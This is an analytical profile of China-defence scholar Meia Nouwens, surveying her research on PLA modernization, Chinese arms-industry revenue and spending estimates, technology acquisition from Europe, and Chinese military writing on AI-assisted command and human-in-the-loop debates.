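# Meia Nouwens on China's military use of AI and the modernization of its armed forces

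## Nouwens's career and the military she studies

Meia Nouwens is a senior fellow at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, where she specialises in Chinese security and defence policy and leads the China Programme. She studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the industry that equips them. Throughout her work, she asks how far China can turn its strength in technology into military strength.

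Ng (2026) reports in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the military gap between China and the United States to be the smallest since 2018, though the United States still leads. A ranking alone cannot show how well the PLA would fight, and Nouwens has spent much of her career studying the difference between owning modern equipment and being able to use it in a war.

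### From European diplomacy to the IISS

Nouwens worked in diplomacy and consulting before she joined the IISS. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Meia Nouwens* (2023), the biography that accompanied her testimony to that congressional advisory body, she worked for the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, as a policy officer in its Taipei office and a trade analyst at the EU delegation to New Zealand. She holds degrees from Macquarie University and Leiden University, and an MPhil in modern Chinese studies from Oxford and Peking University. She spent four years as a private-sector consultant on conflict resolution and post-conflict reconstruction, according to *Meia Nouwens*, a profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank.

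Nouwens began at the IISS as a research fellow for Chinese defence policy and military modernisation. She was a senior fellow by February 2021 and head of the China Programme by January 2023. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network also lists her as head of the programme in its profile *Meia Nouwens*, and says she leads the institute's multidisciplinary research on China and Taiwan.

The IISS is best known for *The Military Balance*, its annual survey of the world's armed forces. As a research fellow, Nouwens contributed to the survey's assessments of China and jointly led a China Security Project with MERICS, according to the Lowy Institute's *Meia Nouwens*. Her later role covers all five IISS offices. *Meia Nouwens*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, adds that she leads the IISS's work on the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road Initiative that covers telecoms networks,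 cables and data centres abroad. She is easily confused with Veerle Nouwens, another specialist on Chinese defence policy, who heads IISS-Asia and helps to organise the Shangri-La Dialogue, the IISS's annual security conference in Singapore, according to Fulcrum's *Veerle Nouwens*.

### How she works

Nouwens relies on open sources, many of them in Chinese. In her testimony to the US commission, *China's Military Diplomacy and Overseas Security Activities* (Nouwens, 2023), she examined company revenues alongside arms-import records and Chinese government plans, including the Five-Year Plan for 2021–2025. She used the plans to work out what Beijing wants and the import records to check that, because the arms China still buys abroad are often ones its own industry cannot make at all or in sufficient quantity.

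China's published defence budget leaves out some military spending. Nouwens explained in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *UK Defence and the Indo-Pacific* (2022) that the IISS adds 33% to the official figure each year to cover the gap. The institute's estimate for 2022 was $290 billion. This fixed mark-up gives a better idea of total spending than the official figure does, but it cannot show whether undeclared spending is growing faster than declared spending.

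A defence budget's growth can slow even as its total rises. In an earlier hearing, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *China's Military Ambitions* (2021), Nouwens noted that the budget's real growth had slowed from 5.9% in 2019 to 5.2% in 2020. She argued that China had to ration its defence money to some extent, even though it was protecting defence while cutting spending on education and foreign affairs.

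Open sources cover some subjects poorly. At the 2021 hearing, an MP asked whether China could paralyse an adversary through cyberattacks. Nouwens said that this was the least reported part of PLA modernization and that she could only infer heavy investment from doctrinal texts, recruitment and the way the PLA had organised its forces. The same caution applies to military AI, because Chinese authors write at length about plans but the PLA discloses little about what it has fielded.

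### An army that belongs to a party

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Political commissars, officers who represent the party inside military units, serve alongside the commanders. Nouwens thinks this arrangement is poorly suited to the kind of war the PLA wants to be able to fight, because fast operations need officers who can decide for themselves. At the 2021 hearing, she said the PLA had experimented with looser decision-making and with involving lower ranks, but the party would allow only so much of this before it began to fear that the PLA was becoming the army of the state. She gave this as one reason for Xi Jinping's constant calls for loyalty.

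After Russia invaded Ukraine, she returned to the tension between professionalism and party loyalty. In the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022), she listed it among the questions that Russia's experience raised for the PLA, along with logistics, maintenance, personnel and air superiority. She added that the PLA has looked to the United States as its model for most of its modernization.

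Equipment is the easier part of the PLA's modernization. Nouwens gave the House of Lords an IISS estimate that China launched more submarines, warships, principal amphibious vessels and auxiliaries between 2014 and 2018 than the German, Indian, Spanish, Taiwanese and British navies combined then had in service. When she asked the PLA some years before 2021 what its main challenge was, the answer began "Kit is fine." The PLA worried instead about whether its people could train realistically and whether its services could fight together.

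Chinese media have discussed these weaknesses openly. One slogan, the "Five Incapables", describes commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Nouwens cited it to MPs but said that no outsider knows how many commanders it fits. Such self-criticism is hard to assess because it also helped to justify Xi's reforms.

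Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The PLA has not fought a war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979. Its five regional theatre commands exist to make the services operate jointly, yet Nouwens told the House of Commons Defence Committee that all five commanders in June 2022 came from the ground forces. She took this as a sign of how entrenched the army remained. Alessio Patalano, a King's College London specialist who testified beside her in 2021, mentioned a medical study of China's nuclear submarine crews. It found more mental health problems than would be expected by US Navy standards and linked them to a faster pace of operations. This is a single study of a small force, but it describes a problem that counting submarines would not reveal.

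### Three strands and three dates

Chinese planners divide modernization into three strands. Mechanization means modern equipment such as ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Informatization means networked forces that share data, and Nouwens also includes the ability to dominate the information space in a war. Intelligentization means the use of AI and other emerging technologies. A related policy, military-civil fusion, aims to make civilian industry and research serve the military, and vice versa.

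The strands depend on one another, since software that analyses battlefield data is of little use if units cannot share that data. In October 2020 the party leadership under Xi nonetheless instructed the PLA to pursue all three at the same time. Less than two years later Nouwens told MPs that informatization was far behind schedule, and that the PLA and Xi himself held this view. If they were right, the PLA took up AI before it had built the networks that military AI relies on.

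Xi has also set three dates. *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation 2025* (2025), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, collects the official wording. The right-hand column below gives Nouwens's interpretations, from her Lowy Institute article and the evidence she gave in 2021 and 2022.

| Date | Official goal | Nouwens's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, the PLA's centenary | Speed up the integrated development of the three strands, and the pace of modernization in theory, organisation, personnel and weapons | A centenary goal for "army-building", with no change to the later dates |
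| 2035 | Basically complete the modernization of national defence and the armed forces | The date to watch: the PLA should be able to displace the United States as the leading military power in the Asia-Pacific |
| 2049, or mid-century | Turn the PLA into a world-class force | Too distant to judge; in 2021 the PLA did not yet have a command for operations worldwide |

### Did China bring its deadline forward?

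Nouwens's response to the 2027 date is an early example of her caution about official announcements. On 29 October 2020 the party's Central Committee ended a meeting known as the Fifth Plenum, and its communique mentioned 2027 alongside army-building and modernization. Some foreign media concluded that Beijing had moved full military modernization forward from 2035 to 2027. Nouwens disagreed in an article for the Lowy Institute, *Is China speeding up military modernisation? It may, but not yet*.

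She based her case on the Chinese text. The leadership had proposed to "accelerate" modernization but set no new deadline, and Chinese leaders had called for faster modernization many times before. They tied 2027 to a set of achievements for the PLA's hundredth anniversary. Some were military, such as better training and joint progress on the three strands. The political ones were carrying out Xi's thinking on the armed forces and upholding the party's absolute leadership over them. Both Xi's speech to the 2017 party congress and China's latest defence white paper gave 2035 as the date for basic completion, and she found little in official documents to suggest that anyone had moved it. She also quoted Taylor Fravel, a PLA specialist at MIT, who thought 2027 was an important milestone but saw no plan for the PLA to be fully modern by then.

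Nouwens thought the mistake was understandable. The English-language *Global Times*, a Chinese party newspaper, had reported 2027 as the date for modernization, and the *South China Morning Post* ran a similar story. Events also made the story believable. The US had just announced more arms sales to Taiwan, and Taiwan's military had reacted to Chinese air incursions more than twice as many times between January and September 2020 as in all of 2019. These events gave China's leaders a motive to hurry, but they weren't evidence of a decision to do so. Nouwens left open that Beijing might still make one.

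A few months later, she told the House of Commons Defence Committee more bluntly that 2027 "is not a military modernisation goal". She explained that the call to accelerate and the 2027 goal appeared in separate sentences.

This blunter version goes too far. The official wording for 2027 does include a faster pace of modernization, and the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* describes a later reorganization of the PLA's information forces as a step towards its "2027 modernization goal". The article's narrower claim is better supported, since the completion date is still 2035 and the Jamestown Foundation cites several analysts who treat 2027 as a transitional milestone.

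Patalano made a separate argument about 2027, telling the Commons committee in June 2022 that by then the PLA had to be able to settle outstanding territorial claims, above all Taiwan, if the party ordered it to. Kyle Amonson and Dane Egli, two analysts whom the Jamestown Foundation cites, likewise see 2027 as a threshold of capability for a possible campaign against Taiwan. These views are compatible with the Lowy article, since a force can be ready for one task before its modernization is complete. Patalano also warned against confusing an order to be ready with a decision to attack, and said that deadlines pressure officers to report that they are ready when they are not.

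### Public evidence and main works

Nouwens often comments in the press, but her fullest public statements are to legislators. Besides the British committees and the US commission, she addressed the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's defence committee on 9 October 2021, according to the Assembly's speaker page. The University of Oxford's *Meia Nouwens* lists a talk on the PLA's strengths and weaknesses on 22 February 2022. On a podcast about the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue, she compared the Chinese and US defence chiefs' speeches for what they indicated about relations between the two countries, according to Chartable's *Takeaways from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024).

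At the hearings she gave opinions on subjects that her studies of industry and technology do not cover. In February 2021 she said the PLA was not ready to take Taiwan by force and did not yet consider itself the equal of the US military. In May 2022 she told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Beijing's timetable for Taiwan was probably much longer than most people thought, because modernization was incomplete and a failed attempt could threaten the party's survival.

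MPs also asked her about autonomous weapons. In 2021 she said it was unrealistic to assume that the PLA would be fighting with "killer robots" by 2049, and that it was too early to tell. In 2022 she reported a firm view within the PLA that humans should stay in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in a decision before a system acts. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Her main works, several of which Nouwens cites in her 2023 testimony, are these:

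- **2018:** a report on China's pursuit of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.
- **September 2020:** *Is China's shipbuilding merger on course?*, an IISS blog article on the union of two state-owned shipbuilders.
- **Late 2020:** the Lowy Institute article on the 2027 goal.
- **February 2021:** *Weighing Giants*, with Lucie Béraud-Sudreau, a study of the growth of China's arms industry.
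- **2021:** a paper on the Digital Silk Road.
- **August 2022:** *A strong 2021 for China's defence companies*, an IISS blog article with Fenella McGerty.
- **January 2023:** testimony to the US commission on how China acquires foreign military technology.
- **2025:** a chapter on Chinese plans for AI in military command.

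## China's sources of military technology and the risks for Europe

The earliest of Nouwens's main works is *Emerging technology dominance*, a report she wrote with Helena Legarda of MERICS on how China obtains dual-use technology and how Europe helps to supply it. Nouwens and Legarda (2018) argued that the Chinese state uses many tools at once to catch up with the West, and that the EU has no coordinated answer. They covered space, cyber, quantum technology, AI, automated systems and robotics.

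### How the tools work together

The Communist Party first picks priority sectors and sets targets for them, and the state then funds them. Under the industrial plan Made in China 2025, for example, Chinese firms were to supply 50% of the country's industrial robots by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Nouwens and Legarda cited an estimate that since 2014 Beijing had announced 1.7 trillion yuan ($250.7 billion) for strategic sectors and for acquiring foreign technology and expertise.

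The government also protects the firms it funds from foreign competition. Public buyers favour Chinese suppliers, while technical standards and rules on storing data in China make it hard for foreign firms to enter some markets without a local partner. Foreign firms that accept a partner bring their know-how with them. Chinese companies also buy foreign firms for their technology. In 2008 a Chinese railway company bought Dynex, a British semiconductor maker whose high-power chips reportedly helped China to develop electromagnetic catapults for an aircraft carrier. In 2016 the appliance manufacturer Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka.

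China acquires some technology without taking over foreign companies. Engines from German-owned manufacturers power Chinese submarines and frigates, in some cases under licences for civilian models. Recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan bring foreign and overseas Chinese scientists to China. Espionage is another source. In 2017, US prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with hacking companies including Siemens.

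These methods reinforce one another. A stolen or purchased design is of little use without engineers who understand it, money to develop it and a customer for the result, and the Chinese state can provide all three.

Nouwens and Legarda had better evidence of China's effort than of its results. Much of their evidence was plans, targets and funding totals. They warned against overstating China's progress in quantum technology, which no military had yet used in operations. They still concluded that China was matching or overtaking Europe in most of the fields they studied.

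### Galileo and the quantum satellite

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, like the American GPS. China became a partner in 2003 and contributed €200 million. The EU excluded China in 2007, but by then China had gained access to information about the project, some of it dual-use. Chinese engineers reportedly used this information in Beidou, China's own navigation system. Nouwens and Legarda based this last claim on a 2013 Reuters investigation, and they did not estimate how much longer Beidou would have taken without European help.

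The quantum satellite began as a European idea. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger proposed it to the European Space Agency, but he said the agency's procedures were so slow that it made no decision. His team turned to China and worked with his former doctoral student Pan Jianwei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China launched the satellite, the world's first of its kind, in August 2016. It may help Beijing build a global quantum communications network, which could protect military and government messages from eavesdroppers.

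Europe let China into the sensitive Galileo project and reconsidered too late. It also failed to back one of its own scientists in the case of the satellite, which stricter investment screening would not have prevented. Nouwens and Legarda therefore advised the EU both to protect its technology and to produce more of it.

### Advice to Europe

In 2018 only 12 EU member states screened foreign investment, and they disagreed about which technologies were sensitive. Export controls were also uneven, because national governments interpreted the EU's rules for themselves. They told Brussels which dual-use licences they had refused but not which they had granted.

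Nouwens and Legarda wanted a stronger EU-wide screening mechanism. Because the draft then under negotiation was non-binding, they suggested as a fallback that willing states align their own rules and admit others over time. EU research money would be an incentive to join. They also called for better cyber defences and for tighter export controls, coordinated with countries such as the United States and Australia under a shared definition of "dual-use". They supported continued research with China, but wanted the EU to specify which fields were too sensitive and research agreements to set out who owns the data and patents.

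They said the EU should produce more technology by assessing what its economies and armed forces will need, funding dual-use research directly and investing in technical education. Existing EU funds were often slow, and none was specifically for dual-use technology. They advised against copying China's state-led model because Europe could build on its private firms, engineering and joint ventures such as Airbus.

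Nouwens told the US commission in January 2023 that the EU's 2019 investment screening regulation called on governments to set up screening but did not require it, and that the European Commission could advise on an investment but not block it. Some states had tightened their rules since the pandemic, but a few had done nothing, and she still called the result a patchwork.

Meanwhile, as the United States became harder to enter, Chinese investors had turned to Europe and shifted their money from large takeovers towards young companies. Chinese venture capital investment in Europe more than doubled in 2021, to €1.2 billion. Rules that apply only above a certain deal size may not cover such investments. The total overstates the military risk, though, because the money went to e-commerce, financial technology and gaming as well as to AI and robotics.

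Research ties are even harder to police. Nouwens cited the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, which examined 2,994 papers that Western European researchers had written with PLA-linked institutions since 2000. Of these, 2,210 involved the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. She advised Congress, much as she advised the EU, to keep academic exchange open, define which fields are off limits, and find other funding for universities and start-ups if Chinese money is unwelcome. She added that governments should coordinate their restrictions, because restrictions in one country push Chinese buyers towards another.

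In 2018 Nouwens and Legarda also listed questions to watch, including when Beidou would cover the whole world. China completed the global network in 2020, as planned. Another was whether China would become more open about how the PLA's Strategic Support Force and the civilian Ministry of State Security divided responsibility for cyber operations. The PLA dissolved that force in April 2024 and set up a separate Cyberspace Force. This clarified the PLA's structure more than its relationship with the ministry.

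### Measuring the state-owned defence groups

State-owned groups make most of China's weapons, but they do not publish full accounts of their defence revenue. For that reason, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) long left them out of its annual ranking of the 100 largest arms companies. Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens (2021), in *Weighing Giants*, set out to fill the gap with estimates for eight groups. The study first appeared online in June 2019. According to Defense News' *Chinese firms bump down Western companies on Top 100 list* (2019), they worked as follows:

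1. They took each group's total revenue from company and government reports, Chinese financial media and other news sources.
2. They went through hundreds of subsidiaries and narrowed them down to 460 mid-level ones.
3. They classified each of these as mainly military or mainly commercial.
4. They assumed that the military share of a group's subsidiaries was also the military share of its revenue.

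For example, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the main aircraft maker, had total revenue of $59.7 billion in 2017, and the researchers estimated that 37.5% of it was military, according to Defense News' *These 7 Chinese companies each topped $5B in defense sales* (2018). That gives defence revenue of about $22.4 billion. The estimates for all eight groups total about $91.5 billion for 2017. The 2018 total was about $97 billion, second only to the United States and just below the combined figure for European companies in the same ranking.

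The fourth step is the weakest because it ignores the size of each business. A group with many small factories making arms and one huge oil business would look more military than it is. The researchers could check their results only against NORINCO, which makes land weapons and was the only group to publish its split between military and civilian revenue. Its figure of 80.8% civilian revenue was close to their estimate.

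Tian and Su (2020) used a different method in their SIPRI paper, *Estimating the Arms Sales of Chinese Companies*. Chinese groups that sell bonds report their civilian sales in some detail and often put the rest under "other", a category that NORINCO describes as confidential. Tian and Su subtracted civilian sales from total sales and counted the remainder as arms sales. AVIC offers no such breakdown, so they counted all its sales of whole aircraft and none of its sales of parts. They found enough information for only four groups. The table compares the two sets of estimates for 2017, with arms revenue as a share of each group's total in brackets.

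| Group | Main military products | Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens | Tian and Su |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVIC | Aircraft | $22.4 billion (38%) | $20.1 billion (34%) |
| NORINCO | Armoured vehicles, artillery | $13.9 billion (22%) | $17.2 billion (27%) |
| China South Industries (CSGC) | Armoured vehicles, small arms | $13.8 billion (31%) | $4.6 billion (10%) |
| China Electronics Technology (CETC) | Radar, electronics | $9.3 billion (31%) | $12.2 billion (40%) |
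| Total | | $59.4 billion | $54.1 billion |

The totals differ by only about 10%, partly because larger differences for individual companies cancel out, so their closeness is weaker evidence that the estimates are robust than Tian and Su took it to be. For CSGC, Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens's figure is three times Tian and Su's, down from an even higher preliminary figure of about $22 billion that Defense News reported in 2018. Their figures for NORINCO and CETC are lower than Tian and Su's. The NORINCO check is also less reassuring than it seemed, because Tian and Su derived an arms share of 27% from the company's bond documents, while its published split implies 19%.

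Both methods support the conclusion that China has the world's second-largest arms industry, but they are too imprecise to give a firm figure for any single group. Better data may not become available. Nouwens told Defense News that figures for 2018 had been much harder to collect than for earlier years, and that one company had blocked access to its website from outside China.

SIPRI has since added Chinese groups to its ranking. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian et al., 2025) shows that the arms revenue of the eight Chinese groups on the list fell by 10% in 2024, to $88.3 billion, while revenue across the whole list rose by 5.9%. Corruption cases had led the Chinese government to delay or review contracts. NORINCO's arms revenue fell by 31% after its chair and the head of its military division were removed, while that of the shipbuilder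 CSSC grew by 8.7%.

Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens studied a different set of eight groups, so comparing the two totals would not show whether the industry has grown since 2017. The fall in 2024 suggests procurement problems more than a loss of technical skill, because companies can still build equipment that the government has stopped ordering.

### What China spends on defence

Nouwens and Béraud-Sudreau also examined China's total military spending in a March 2020 IISS paper, *Assessing Chinese Defence Spending*. The IISS adds other spending to the official budget, including the cost of the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Spending on military research is especially hard to estimate because civilian ministries, universities and companies pay for some of it. The IISS assumed that 10% of the budgets of government research institutes went to defence.

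Yerger, Hodgins and Ma (2024) argued in *Estimating Foreign Military Investment*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, that the true share is probably much higher. They put China's 2020 military budget at about $500 billion, nearly twice SIPRI's estimate and roughly 66% of the US military budget.

Extra research spending explains only part of the difference, because Yerger and colleagues also converted yuan into dollars differently. The IISS and SIPRI use market exchange rates, which work well for goods traded internationally. But China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers far less than the United States does, so a dollar's worth of yuan buys more. Yerger and colleagues built an index of military costs to allow for this. A similar adjustment in War on the Rocks, a defence website, produced an estimate of $474 billion for 2024, against an official budget of $232 billion.

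SIPRI's *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021) put spending in 2019 at $240 billion, about 37% above the official figure and close to the 33% that the IISS usually adds. The IISS and SIPRI figures are therefore better for judging what China pays, and the larger figures are better for judging what its money buys. The 10% assumption is open to doubt in either case, but the alternative is uncertain too. Yerger and colleagues assumed that the universities with the closest military ties spend about half their research budgets on defence, and called their evidence for this anecdotal.

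### What the industry still needs from abroad

In her 2023 testimony, Nouwens said that China's defence industry could support the PLA in nearly all areas of modern equipment, and that it had to get fewer and fewer technologies from abroad. The industry had depended first on the Soviet Union and later, after the West cut off military technology in 1989, on Russia.

Engines were the clearest exception. In 2019 she and Béraud-Sudreau named aircraft engines, naval propulsion and combat-management systems as the industry's weak areas. Engines for aircraft and ships still made up the largest share of China's arms imports between 2015 and 2020. China has kept investing in them. Scarazzato and colleagues found that the arms revenue of AECC, the state-owned maker of aircraft engines, rose by 9.6% in 2024, while that of most other Chinese groups fell. Higher revenue does not show that AECC has closed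 the gap in quality.

China was also weakened by its dependence on foreign chips, which US export controls now target. Nouwens cited research that China could produce only 15.3% of the semiconductors it needed. It also imported precision measuring tools and chipmaking machines. Arms trade records miss many such goods. C4ADS, an American research group, found that almost 20% of imports by companies in China's defence industry came from the United States, and that eight of the ten largest suppliers were US allies.

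Nouwens thought China also had too few scientists and engineers, and that many of them needed better training, which left it reliant on foreign universities. Copying foreign weapons had saved the PLA years of development, but she cited the researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argue that the more complex weapons become, the harder it is to use stolen designs. If they are right, China will find it harder to overcome its remaining weaknesses through theft, and foreign experts will become more valuable to it than stolen designs.

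### Military-civil fusion in practice

Beijing hopes private companies can help close these gaps through a policy that Nouwens and Legarda called civil–military integration. In 2018 they saw signs of progress. The party had created a central commission to oversee the policy, and CETC had launched a record-breaking drone swarm using aircraft from a private company, Skywalker Technology. Another private firm had exhibited a supersonic cruise missile. They wrote that all China's major technology companies had been quick to embrace the policy, whereas Google had left a Pentagon AI project after employees objected. But they thought bringing private firms and state-owned groups together was still difficult.

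By 2023 Nouwens gave that difficulty more weight. She told the US commission that private companies still found it hard to break into a state-dominated industry, and that early Chinese reporting suggested "varied success".

In October 2025, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata argued that China had absorbed military-civil fusion into a broader national system and that the effort was succeeding. Their assessment is more favourable than that of Nouwens, who relied on a study from January 2021. The policy may have advanced since then.

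The two views may also concern different kinds of success. Private firms can supply the PLA with drones, software and research while state-owned groups keep the big contracts for ships and aircraft. Nouwens's point about barriers to entry would then still hold for major weapons but have little bearing on AI and other fields where private companies lead. The share of PLA contracts that private firms win, and what those contracts are for, would be a better test than the number of partnerships or official declarations.

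### Chinese-built networks in other countries

China's technology companies also build networks abroad, which already concerned Nouwens and Legarda in 2018. They noted fears that Huawei, which was bidding to build Germany's 5G network, might install hidden access points in its equipment. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence work. Nouwens and Legarda also asked whether China would use the telecoms networks it was building under the Belt and Road Initiative to collect more data.

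In their 2021 paper on the Digital Silk Road, Nouwens and her co-authors discussed the risks for Western defence firms whose customers use Chinese-built networks. A company that sells a radar or a fighter aircraft has to share technical information with the buyer's government, and often with local contractors who help maintain it. Some of that information may pass through the buyer's national networks or be stored in its data centres. The company can secure its own systems, but it does not choose who builds the customer's systems, and investment screening in Europe cannot protect the data held on them.

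## What Nouwens finds in Chinese plans for AI in command

Most of Nouwens's earlier research dealt with how China obtains military technology, but her October 2025 paper, *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), examined what the PLA wants to do with AI. As far as outsiders can tell, the PLA has so far used AI mainly in drones and other weapons, and in support work such as sorting sensor data and predicting when equipment will need repair. Nouwens argued that Chinese military researchers now also want to use it in command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. Some of them write about a "command brain" that would analyse the battlefield and propose or take decisions. Nouwens thinks such a system is still a long way off.

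The idea predates 2025. Iida's *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) described a debate in which PLA authors expected officers and AI to share command decisions. Nouwens added detail about what the system would do, which decisions it would make and what obstacles Chinese authors see.

### Her sources and their limits

Frohman and Rausch published Nouwens's chapter in *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*, with other papers from a 2024 conference on the PLA. She drew on earlier Western research, *PLA Daily* (the armed forces' official newspaper), and papers in Chinese academic journals. Many of the Chinese authors work at PLA institutions such as the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science.

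Nouwens acknowledged that an author at a PLA university may be giving a personal opinion unrelated to the PLA's current research. She also acknowledged that China has steadily restricted foreign access to its academic databases, so much of the relevant work is probably inaccessible.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, treated *PLA Daily* as better evidence of official thinking. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, and prints nothing without authorization. Both views can be right, since editors may let authors disagree about a future technology. A single article is therefore weak evidence of policy, while a position that the paper repeats for years is much stronger evidence. Several of the most striking ideas in Nouwens's chapter come from single articles.

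Other researchers have found much the same hopes and worries. Koichiro Takagi reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles, and RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. Their agreement suggests that Nouwens did not pick an unusual sample. But all three reviews rely on the same kind of published writing, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the PLA has built.

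Public contracts show interest in AI across the PLA's services, but Nouwens concluded that outsiders cannot measure how much AI the PLA uses. She suggested watching civilian technology instead. Software that helps Chinese doctors make decisions could indicate progress towards AI command, and AI in gaming could indicate progress in military simulation. The medical comparison may mislead, though, because hospitals treat many patients and can record the outcomes, while the PLA has no recent wars to learn from.

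### Why the PLA wants help with decisions

Chinese planners expect future wars to be contests between systems, which they call "systems confrontation". They think a force wins more by breaking up the network of sensors, communications and command posts that connects the enemy's forces than by having greater numbers. Each side has to see what is happening, decide and act before the other does, and commanders have to do this with far more data than their predecessors had.

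An article in PLA Daily (2021) compared how long it took to observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle known as the OODA loop, in recent wars. It gave about three days for the 1991 Gulf War, three hours for Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes for Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes for Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the article, drones could find and strike a target almost at once. The series does not show that whole armies now decide this quickly, because the last figure covers only drones, but it does explain why PLA authors think human commanders are becoming too slow.

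Another group, with members from a university, the PLA Navy and a shipbuilding company, argued that a delay at a higher headquarters lengthens the decision cycle of every unit below it.

Besides the "Five Incapables" of its commanders, the PLA's leaders worry about a lack of combat experience, which they call the "peace disease", as Frohman and Rausch note. Nouwens chose to study an intelligent battlefield command system because it addresses poor decision-making, and simulation because it addresses inexperience.

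The United States also motivates the PLA's plans. Nouwens found that the PLA wants AI command for much the same purposes as the US and other militaries, and that Chinese authors follow foreign work closely. One expected the US military to set up an initial intelligent combat system by 2035 and fully integrate it by 2050. These dates nearly match Xi's modernization goals for the PLA, set for 2035 and 2049. Nouwens thinks American timelines probably influence Chinese ones, but she found no public source that ties the PLA's AI command system to either of Xi's dates.

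### From sensor data to orders

If an enemy fired missiles and drones at a Chinese air base, for example, radars, satellites and ships would all detect parts of the attack and report them in different formats. The system would first combine these reports into one picture, then identify each object, judge which ones threatened the base most, and match those to the available interceptors. As the attack developed, it would update the picture and change the plan.

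For larger operations, the system would also help commanders choose between plans. Nouwens cites *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入*, an article by Zhou, Liu and Zhang on bringing AI into military command. They wrote that AI could search large amounts of data for patterns a person would miss, generate plans and select the best of them, and test a plan in a simulator before anyone acted on it. They compared AI to an analyst who draws on every source at once.

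Some authors want to shorten the process further by giving more authority to the "edge", the units and weapons closest to the fighting. These would carry enough computing power to analyse data themselves. If the attack on the air base cut a missile battery's link to headquarters, the battery could still choose targets using its own radar. While the links held, a shared "cloud brain" would coordinate the units. Nouwens describes this as a flatter and more distributed form of command. It would be a large change for an army whose party leadership has been reluctant to let junior officers decide for themselves.

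The authors also want to attack the enemy's decision-making. They write about corrupting its data, knocking out its computing centres, exploiting flaws in its algorithms and disrupting its commanders' judgment. Nouwens notes that they give little detail on how to attack an algorithm.

Parts of this literature are close to science fiction. One 2021 article proposed brain–computer interfaces that would let commanders stay linked to the system while asleep. Such passages support Nouwens's view that much of the writing is aspiration, and they are a reason for caution about the more confident claims beside them.

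### Which decisions machines would take

The clearest proposal for dividing authority comes from a 2019 *PLA Daily* article in which three researchers at the Academy of Military Science separated command into three levels. The table follows Nouwens's account of the article.

| Level | Who would decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Mostly machines | Air defence and other tasks that are too fast for people; humans keep special operations and politically sensitive tasks |
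| Campaign | Machines in part | When to start and end a campaign, which targets to attack, how to allocate forces, whom to appoint as campaign commanders |
| Strategic | Humans, with AI as an adviser | When to start and end a war, whom to appoint as strategic commanders, whether to use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

In the air base example, the system would fire the interceptors without waiting for an officer, because the missiles might arrive within minutes. It might also make some of the campaign decisions that follow, such as moving air-defence units from a port to the base or choosing which enemy airfields to strike in return. Only China's leaders could decide to widen the war or use nuclear weapons. AI could show them options, but the authors insisted that humans must keep strategic command because it involves politics, diplomacy and the economy.

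Nouwens objected that the authors did not seem to have considered how a tactical or campaign decision could have strategic effects. Suppose the air-defence system mistakes an American patrol aircraft for an incoming drone and shoots it down. China's leaders would still have the sole right to decide on war, but they would face a crisis they had not chosen. The exception for politically sensitive tasks helps only if someone recognises the danger beforehand, and shooting down an apparent drone would look routine.

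The line between campaigns and wars is just as unclear. A machine could decide when to launch a campaign but not when to launch a war, even though a war starts with its first campaign. The party guards its control over military appointments, so it is also hard to imagine it letting software choose campaign commanders.

The three researchers may not speak for the PLA as a whole. On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article arguing that AI should enhance human commanders, not replace them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) explains that the author preferred people to plan and AI to carry out the plan. That gives machines a smaller role at the campaign level than the 2019 scheme did.

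Lim found that the cautious position is common. In 2018, 45 *PLA Daily* articles said explicitly that a human commander should make the final decision over AI-enabled operations, and in 2025, 153 did. Most of this rise reflects growing coverage of AI, since the share of such articles among all those mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim counted keywords and did not read each article closely, but the counts show that the newspaper has kept repeating the point.

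The two positions may apply to different periods. Several writers Nouwens read expect people to take part in decisions at first and the systems to act alone later. Others think people will stay in charge until AI reaches human-level general intelligence. One group argued that too much human involvement would lose a fast war, while too little would leave nobody able to press the "pause key" in an emergency. In 2022, Nouwens had reported that the PLA firmly favoured human involvement, but these writers are more divided.

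### Simulation for officers and for AI

Simulation is further along than the command system, and the PLA already uses it for command training and wargames. Officers can test a new concept, fight an AI opponent, or replay historical battles to study the commanders' decisions. They can also rehearse how orders and information should pass between departments, regional theatre commands and the services. Nouwens inferred from these rehearsals that the PLA is still working out its command procedures after Xi's reorganization.

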